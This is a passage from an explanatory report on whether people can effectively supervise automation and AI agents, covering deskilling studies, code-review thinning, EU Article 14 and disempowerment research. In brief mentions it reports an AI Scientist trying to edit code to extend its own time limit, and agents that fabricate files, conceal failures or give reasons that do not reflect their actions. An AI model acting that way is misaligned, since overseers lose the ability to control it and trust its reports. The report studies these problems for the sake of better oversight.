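In earlier experiments in the series, brain and heart recordings showed that novices with a touchscreen worked harder when operating controls than when checking them, but their questionnaire ratings showed no difference. A plant that relies only on operators' ratings may therefore underestimate how demanding a task is.

The timing of a test also distorts its results. Plants usually validate a system before it starts up, when the operators have just finished training and may have spent years running the old plant by hand. Five years later, some of them will have left and the rest will have had little practice. Even an annual drill overstates their ability if it follows a refresher course, so the instructor should run the measured test before teaching.

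### What to track after start-up

The NRC expects plants to monitor performance and correct any decline before it compromises safety, for example by using the simulator sessions operators already attend. It does not expect them to repeat the full validation periodically. Records from ordinary operation can help show when a new test is due.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
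| Time since last manual operation | Who has had no recent practice | How well they did, or whether they practised the hard cases |
| Override and bypass rates | Where operators distrust the automation or equipment needs repair | Whether each override was right, or how many went unrecorded |
| Alarm response times | Where operators are overloaded or have too little time | Whether they understood the fault |
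| Unexplained mode changes | Where the automation surprises operators | Changes that nobody noticed |

A plant should record how long it has been since each person last did each task manually. A crew average can look acceptable even when one person does all the manual work. The plant should also record the conditions in which each person practised.

A falling override rate may mean that the automation has improved or that operators have stopped checking it. To tell which, a reviewer can examine a sample of the overrides and a sample of the automatic actions that operators let stand. Obvious errors in the second sample suggest that operators have stopped checking.

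For alarms, HSE recommends monitoring how long operators take to accept an alarm and how long they take to respond. The two can differ greatly, because an operator in an alarm flood may silence alarms within seconds without reading them. The time until the first correct action is therefore the useful measure, and alarm counts help to interpret it. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) covers two such counts, critical alarms per operator hour and standing alarms, which remain active for long periods. Plants should calculate alarm rates by the shift or the hour so that they notice shifts with very high rates. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes one in which Esso investigators counted 8,500 alarms in 12 hours, or about 12 a minute.

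Mode changes take more work to track. The control system can log every change, and a reviewer can match most of them to a command or a planned automatic step. For the rest, someone has to ask the operators whether they noticed the change and knew the reason. If a plant counts only the changes operators report, the least attentive crews will have the lowest counts because they miss more changes.

None of these indicators measures whether an operator would succeed in an emergency, so the plant should decide in advance which values will trigger a new test. Software updates and staff changes should also trigger one. In the example with the 12-minute alarm, the other steps take 6 minutes, so diagnosis can take no more than 6. If drills show that the slower operators are approaching that limit, the plant needs to give them more practice, make the alarm sound earlier or automate the response.

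## Supervising AI assistants and agents

A company that relies on its programmers to catch an AI's mistakes, like a plant that relies on its operators to answer alarms, needs to know whether those people have the skill, attention, time and information to do so. An AI *assistant* only suggests or drafts, while an *agent* also acts, for example by editing files and running programs. Most of the measurements come from medicine and programming, where hospitals record what doctors find and software companies record who reviewed each change.

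### Doctors working without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, they used the software for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

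Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

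This was an observational study, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. But rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

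The detection rate with the software on is another reason for doubt. At 25.3 percent, it was also below the 28.4 percent the doctors had achieved before they had any software, though chance could explain that difference. Something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection in those months, or the doctors may have become less careful whether the software was on or off.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would hardly change on their own over a few months. That makes it less likely that they forgot what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have been less attentive on days without the software, which would call for a different remedy.

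There is much stronger evidence that the software helps while it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, and The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the British COLO-DETECT trial also found more adenomas with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of these trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the unaided group may already have grown used to the software. Researchers could settle this only by measuring the same doctors before they first use the software.

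### Programmers learning something new

Experimenters can more easily test whether AI help stops people from gaining a skill, because they can randomly assign who gets the help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

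The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not.

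Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
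| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

In Learn Anthropic's *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, the programmers without AI averaged 67 percent, and those who used the assistant to understand the code did about as well. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Curious people may both ask more questions and learn more, so the table does not show that telling everyone to ask questions would work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chat assistants because agents require less thought from the user, but they did not test this.

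Other experiments give mixed evidence. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 percent of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 48 percent of those who had used ChatGPT. On one task, the students without AI had also worked nearly twice as long, so they had more time to remember their code. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved fewer per minute on their own, 3.42 compared with 3.86. But they had chosen to ask, so they may have been weaker at the puzzles from the start.

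An older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm to learning. Beginners with a code generator got more of their training tasks right, and once it was removed they did as well as those who had trained without it. A week later they did slightly better, though the difference could have been chance. The training also had them change code by hand after each writing task, which may have protected their learning.

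### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, by default asks the user to approve each action. Letting it act without asking moves it from level 5 to about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, although the user can still interrupt.

According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops.

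Experienced users may stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise, and it fits their higher rate of interruption. But the figures do not show that they watch more closely. They still let 91 percent of turns run without interruption, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that they don't intervene much more often than beginners. Turns may also contain more actions than they used to. Between late September and early January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

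Experience may not have caused the change, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by the Greek Courier, includes Anthropic's caveat that some users may simply have been changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a figure that users approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. A careful user would approve just as many if 93 percent of the requests were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The number of harmful actions users let through is what matters, and neither approval rates nor interruption rates measure it.

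### When output doubled

Programmers usually submit their work as *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

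The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show the growth in the total, which rose to about 310 pull requests for every 100 before. People commented on about 65 of those 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so they did more reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

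He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A controlled experiment they cite also found that code written with AI was no harder for later developers to maintain. But their measures miss security holes and other faults that take months to appear, and nobody can undo a fault until someone notices it. The study is good evidence that human review became thinner, but it doesn't establish how much harm that did.

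The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and its review figures are simple trends over time. The AI-written changes that people did review took about 20 percent longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to approval or rejection, and drew about 9 percent more comments, so reviewers were not simply approving them.

Public software projects show a similar but less certain pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in projects run by AI developers, human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for AI-assisted changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted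 results by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for much of it.

The reviewers at He's company had the authority to reject any change, but their workload doubled, so they could exercise that authority over a smaller share of the work.

### Knowing what an agent has done

Reviewers also need to know what an agent did, and finding out can take a long time. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had accessed an Australian government portal in June.

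In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists there set a task, run an agent and then examine its results and logs, rather than watching it work. Some results that looked complete turned out to rest on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

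These cases are direct evidence that a plausible result can hide a bad method. They come from people whose job is to look for such failures, so they do not show how often ordinary users miss them. They are also better evidence about checking finished work than about supervising an agent while it runs.

Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. A pause button doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. They add that users often take the blame for failures they had no means of preventing, and argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should therefore share the responsibility. One laboratory can't prove this, but it follows reasonably from the conditions they list.

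An agent may also try to change the limits on its work. Passi and Singh report that Sakana AI set a time limit on experiments run by its "AI Scientist", and that when some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Limits on an agent should be kept where the agent cannot change them, just as a plant engineer would not let a pump controller rewrite the safety trip that stops the pump.

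### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. Agents can do irreversible harm, and neither advance testing nor a check of the final output catches every error, so someone has to supervise them while they work. Supervision requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, but prolonged use of AI weakens all three, so "oversight degrades the overseer". They present this as Bainbridge's irony applied to agents.

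They also describe a problem that the industrial plants Bainbridge wrote about did not have. Developers train many AI systems partly on people's approval. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training could reward agents for confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. Users would then check even less, making their approvals even less reliable for training.

This is a position paper with no new data. It draws on a large literature about automation, but much of its evidence on declining abilities comes from people who used AI to do a task, like the Polish doctors, rather than people who spent months supervising agents. The training loop is a hypothesis. The paper cites studies showing that users prefer flattering models and that agents sometimes conceal failures, but it cites no case in which overseers' fatigue made an agent harder to check. Passi also co-wrote the Data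 & Society report, so the two works are not independent.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to do it. Others think better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary, but say users still need attention and judgement to benefit from explanations. To those who expect AI to become reliable enough to need no oversight, they reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that inattentive users' approvals would be a poor basis for making AI more reliable.

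### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
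- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

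These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Writing code is not on the list, so Article 14 will not cover most of the programming described above.

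Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do, but barely address whether they realistically can do it at each decision. Article 14 does require effective oversight and mentions automation bias, but it sets no minimum for how often an overseer must catch an error. A supplier could provide a stop button and a manual, and the overseer might still have too little time to use them. Evidence of effective oversight would have to come from trials with real overseers, like those that nuclear regulators require for control rooms.

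### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies but tested none of them. Researchers have tested some of the ideas elsewhere, mostly on simpler tasks than supervising an agent.

One way to reduce overreliance on AI is to make people think before they see its answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals, with a simulated AI giving advice. Some had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who were simply given the advice with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. The method is better suited to a single important decision, such as a diagnosis, than to supervising an agent that takes hundreds of small steps.

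Users may supervise an agent better if it asks for fewer approvals. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and its user has 20 minutes to answer them, or 12 seconds for each. If the agent may do harmless things such as reading files without asking, and only 10 requests remain, the user has two minutes for each. The danger is that someone has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and may misjudge them. Related changes may also be easier to judge together than one at a time.

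Companies, including the one He and colleagues studied, already use AI to review AI-written work. This saves reviewers' time, but He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to review, but the study found no sign that it solves this problem. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, in which case it is not an independent safeguard.

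Regular work without AI is meant to preserve skill, like manual flying for pilots. It may also help people stay attentive. In a 1996 laboratory study, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found that people caught more of an automated monitor's failures after doing the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. But nobody has shown that occasional unaided examinations would restore the Polish doctors' detection rate, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials.

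Organisations can also change what they reward. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes don't need a human reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues want an overseer who does not benefit from approving the work. These proposals rest on plausible reasoning about incentives rather than on a trial in which some teams kept their old targets.

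An organisation could test whether any of these changes works by planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-ray screens. Unlike an approval rate, this directly measures how many errors get past a reviewer, although small samples are imprecise. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The organisation would therefore need to pool results from many reviewers. It would also need to remove every planted error before the work is used.

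## How far the lessons apply to AI that widens human options

Suppose an office manager used to run three projects at a time, such as an office move, a supplier contract and a training course. She now has AI agents that compare bids, draft contracts, book rooms and write to suppliers, so she can run twenty. The agents give her more options, but whether they also give her more control depends partly on how far the experience of pilots and plant operators applies to her.

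### The argument from automation

The argument that it does apply has four premises:

1. When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it becomes its supervisor.
2. Supervisors who no longer do the task tend to lose practice and know less about what is happening, and they may lack the time or authority to correct the machine.
3. AI agents turn their users into supervisors.
4. AI does not remove the difficulties that supervisors of older machines had.

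If all four are true, people who hand more work to AI will tend to have less control over the results unless someone acts to preserve it.

AI agents turn their users into supervisors, although an assistant that only answers questions may leave most of the work with the user. Supervising automation tends to harm supervisors, but there are exceptions, such as the licensed nuclear crews and the pilots who had terrain warnings. The claim that AI does not remove the old difficulties is the least certain of the four, because AI differs from an autopilot in several ways.

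The argument also involves comparing the manager with someone doing the same work by hand, but she could have run only three of her twenty projects that way. Suppose nine in ten of her projects used to end as she intended, and only half do now. With three projects, an average of 2.7 succeeded and 0.3 failed. With twenty, an average of 10 succeed and 10 fail. If a failed project does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a successful one does good, she was better off with three.

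As long as she can go back to running three projects as well as she did before, the agents have only added to her options. She loses that fallback if her own skills fade or her employer comes to expect twenty projects.

### What carries over

The studies of doctors and programmers gave suggestive but mixed evidence that people lose practice when they delegate to AI. It is easier to predict that they will lose track of the current state of the work. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed at least 15 minutes to catch up on a single process. If the manager needed 15 minutes for each project, catching up on twenty would take her five hours.

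Her attention is also limited. If each project produces six decisions a week that need her judgement, and each decision takes 15 minutes, twenty projects take 30 hours of her week. Two more decisions per project would raise that to 40. She can reduce the load by letting the agents decide more, but then she controls less of what happens.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Some safeguards therefore have to be automatic, as in a process plant. For example, a fixed spending limit can stop a payment that a manager would have noticed only a day later.

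Finally, authority can exist only on paper. The manager is free to reject any recommendation, but she may stop doing so. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a quantity ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice. After each exchange, it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η / (η + δ). With invented values of 0.09 and 0.01, the manager would end up following the advice nine times in ten, although she could have refused it every time.

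Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still secure no matter what the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, more reliance never increases that power and may reduce it. An adviser rewarded for approval may also gain from building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser does best by only answering in a session of fifteen exchanges, but by also building reliance in a session of sixteen.

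Oberman calls the reliance formula a caricature, and the paper does not test it on people. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own. Because the definition of power assumes the worst possible adviser, a manager who follows excellent advice counts as losing power even if her projects go better. The model is useful mainly for showing that checking once, when the system is installed, that people have a right to refuse is weak evidence of how often they will use it a year later.

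### What is different about AI

A high-pressure trip works because someone can measure the pressure and set a limit, but no instrument measures whether a contract is a bad deal. Mitchell and colleagues note that there is often no single correct answer to compare an agent's output with, and that nobody can list every way an agent might fail, because its makers designed it for tasks they had not specified. The manager can still set limits on what she can count, such as spending, deadlines and the number of outside emails. These limits would catch an agent that overspends, but not one that stays within budget and chooses the wrong supplier.

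Unlike the autopilot on Flight 006, AI can explain itself. The manager can ask why an agent preferred one bid and what would change its recommendation. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting one source for another. Plant instruments can also mislead people, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did, but an agent's explanation can be harder to doubt because it is fluent and answers the manager's question. She should therefore check explanations against the agent's log of actions or something outside the agent's control, such as the supplier's letter.

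AI can also teach. A manager who doesn't understand a lease can have an agent explain each clause and test her on it. The programmers who learned most from their assistant used it in a similar way. This is an advantage over older automation, but only if she uses it, and she may skip it when she has a deadline.

Airline pilots need licences and regular simulator checks, but nobody requires an office manager to show that she can supervise twenty AI agents or take over from one. She may never have practised stopping an agent partway through a task. Without a rule or an accident to prompt it, her employer may see little reason to train her.

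The strongest reason for optimism is that office work can often wait. A draft contract can stay unsigned until Monday, so the manager can use Bainbridge's remedy of stopping first and looking for the fault afterwards. Stopping does not help once a payment has left the account, a confidential file has gone to the wrong person or a record has been deleted. The manager needs to approve these actions in advance, while many other actions can go ahead and be corrected later.

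Frequent mistakes may also help. An agent that gets something wrong every day keeps its user checking its work, just as frequent alarms kept plant operators thinking about the process. If agents improve until they make only a few mistakes a year, the user's situation will become more like a pilot's.

The comparison with aviation is closest when an agent's actions are fast, hard to judge and impossible to undo. It is much weaker for drafts and plans that the manager can read before anyone acts on them.

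### Whether people and machines can both gain control

Shneiderman holds that people and computers can both have a high degree of control. This fits the manager's case if the agents handle bookings and drafts while she decides what each project should achieve. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental gains in AI capability could move control away from people without any AI system trying to seize power.

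The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately by voting and by choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human workers, which gives people influence that nobody had to plan. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers. If AI replaced most of that labour, people would lose much of their income and the bargaining power that comes from being needed. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens.

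Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that keeps close human oversight may lose business to one that delegates more to AI. Companies and individuals may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. The effects spread because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion.

One objection is that earlier technology usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic while a person still decides what to calculate, but AI may eventually do both.

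They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain well off but decide less and less of what the economy does, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and materials. The manager could become relatively disempowered without noticing a problem, since her salary might rise every year while she makes fewer decisions.

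The argument holds even if she loses no skill. She might supervise three projects perfectly and still have to accept twenty because a rival firm offers the same service without the checks. Better displays and more practice would not relieve that competitive pressure.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, AI might replace people in some jobs and leave them essential in others. That would weaken the prediction of a complete and permanent loss of control more than the claim that competition already encourages companies to delegate to AI.

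People also disagree about whether rules can hold back the competitive pressure. Airlines compete fiercely, yet they still fly with two pilots because regulators require it of all of them. A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of dropping human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues would expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such rules. The two-pilot rule has survived decades of automation, but airlines needed pilots throughout that time, so it does not show what happens once people are no longer needed.

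### Assistants trained to increase a person's control

Some researchers have tried to build assistants that directly increase people's control. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) reported what they believed was the first successful test of this idea with real users. Twenty people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change their commands but could not detect where the flags were.

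Du and colleagues trained one version of the copilot to land successfully and gave another version an extra reward for keeping the spacecraft controllable. To calculate this extra reward, the software simulated ten random continuations from the current position and measured how widely the final positions spread. Each person played 50 rounds with each version. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time with the first version and 33 percent with the version that received the extra reward.

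Players also rated their control higher with the second copilot (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked. When Du and colleagues made the extra reward too large, the copilot tended to override the player, who wanted to land, and hover instead. Hovering scores well because a hovering spacecraft can still go almost anywhere.

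A separate simulation compared increasing a person's options with guessing their goal. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, trapped by blocks that an assistant could move. When the assistant chose between two possible goals and one of them was right, the person always reached it, in an average of 2.6 steps. When the real goal was not among the two, the person succeeded only 55 percent of the time. With an assistant that increased their options, the person succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. Increasing options is therefore most useful when the person's goal is unknown.

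Better results can come with less control. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed a spacecraft 14 percent of the time on their own and 68.2 percent of the time with a copilot, but the copilot reduced their autonomy. They preferred an assistant that intervened selectively and rated it higher for control and ease of use.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They trained it to continue only while the next text was predictable and to stop where the programmer would likely have to make a decision. Eighteen programmers spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 with one without this training, whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither the programmers nor the researchers knew which assistant was in use.

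| | Trained to leave decisions to the user | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight percent of the programmers said they would rather use the trained assistant. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the assistant gave them more control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Ellis and colleagues used only competitive programming problems, which have clear tests of success.

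Their method also treats predictable text as something the user doesn't need to decide. An agent trained this way might fill in the standard parts of the manager's supplier contract and stop at the price. But those parts could include an automatic renewal clause, which she might have wanted to remove.

### When helping one person costs another

The manager shares meeting rooms, budgets and specialists with her colleagues, so her agents may increase her control by reducing theirs. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid. An assistant moves boxes to help a user, while a bystander tries to reach their own goals.

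Yang and colleagues measured how much the bystander's next three actions affected what happened. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this influence was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered, out of 100 layouts per row.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's control | Trained to infer the user's goal |
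|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition, even a small drop in influence counts. An assistant that was equally likely to help or harm the bystander would therefore score about 50 percent, and only the 96 percent figure is far above that. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to do so because it was trained on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

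More powerful assistants did not always do more harm, so the choice of objective matters as well as capability. Some of the harm came from inaction. In one layout, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them never helped the user. The characters were simulated and the bystanders could not adapt or complain, so the percentages do not apply to offices. But Yang and colleagues give an example of how the same mechanism could work in one, where an assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager and leaves the rest of the team without them.

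Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's control. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this raised the bystander's influence in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that combines the power of everyone affected and accounts for fairness between people and over time. Anyone designing such an objective has to decide how much one person's control is worth compared with another's, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no established answer.

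### Testing the manager's control

A manager needs information, time, skill and effective authority to control a project. Each can fail in an observable way.

| | What must be true | What would show that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She knows the state of the project from more than the agent's summary | Her account of the project contradicts the records |
| Time | She can review important decisions before they take effect | Payments or contracts go out before she has read them |
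| Skill | She can recognise a bad result and take over the work | She misses planted errors or cannot finish the task without the agent |
| Authority | The agent stops when she tells it to, and her employer accepts a delay | The agent carries on, or her employer overrules her whenever she pauses a project |

Her employer should make the same checks before she starts using agents, because otherwise nobody can tell whether her control has grown. If she controlled three projects before and now controls twelve of the twenty, it has. But she is also responsible for the eight she does not control, and the harm they could cause counts against the gain.

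A small sample can reveal a serious problem. If she has lost track of eight projects, asking her about five of all her projects, chosen at random, would miss all eight only about 5 percent of the time. The questions used to test an operator's awareness during a shift would also work here.

She should also write down what she wants from each project before it begins. Suppose 14 of the 20 finish within budget, as she asked. That shows little control if the agents would have kept 14 within budget whatever she had asked for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a similar comparison for monitoring the power that users retain. It requires interaction logs to show how often people attain their goals and how often chance alone would meet those goals.

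Records of her reviews can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work is more complex. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. If her employer judged her by review time, she could leave documents open on her screen to make her reviews look longer.

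If she fails these checks, she can try running fewer projects or limiting some agents to drafts until she passes. If her employer won't allow either, more training won't solve the problem, because she lacks the authority to make these changes.
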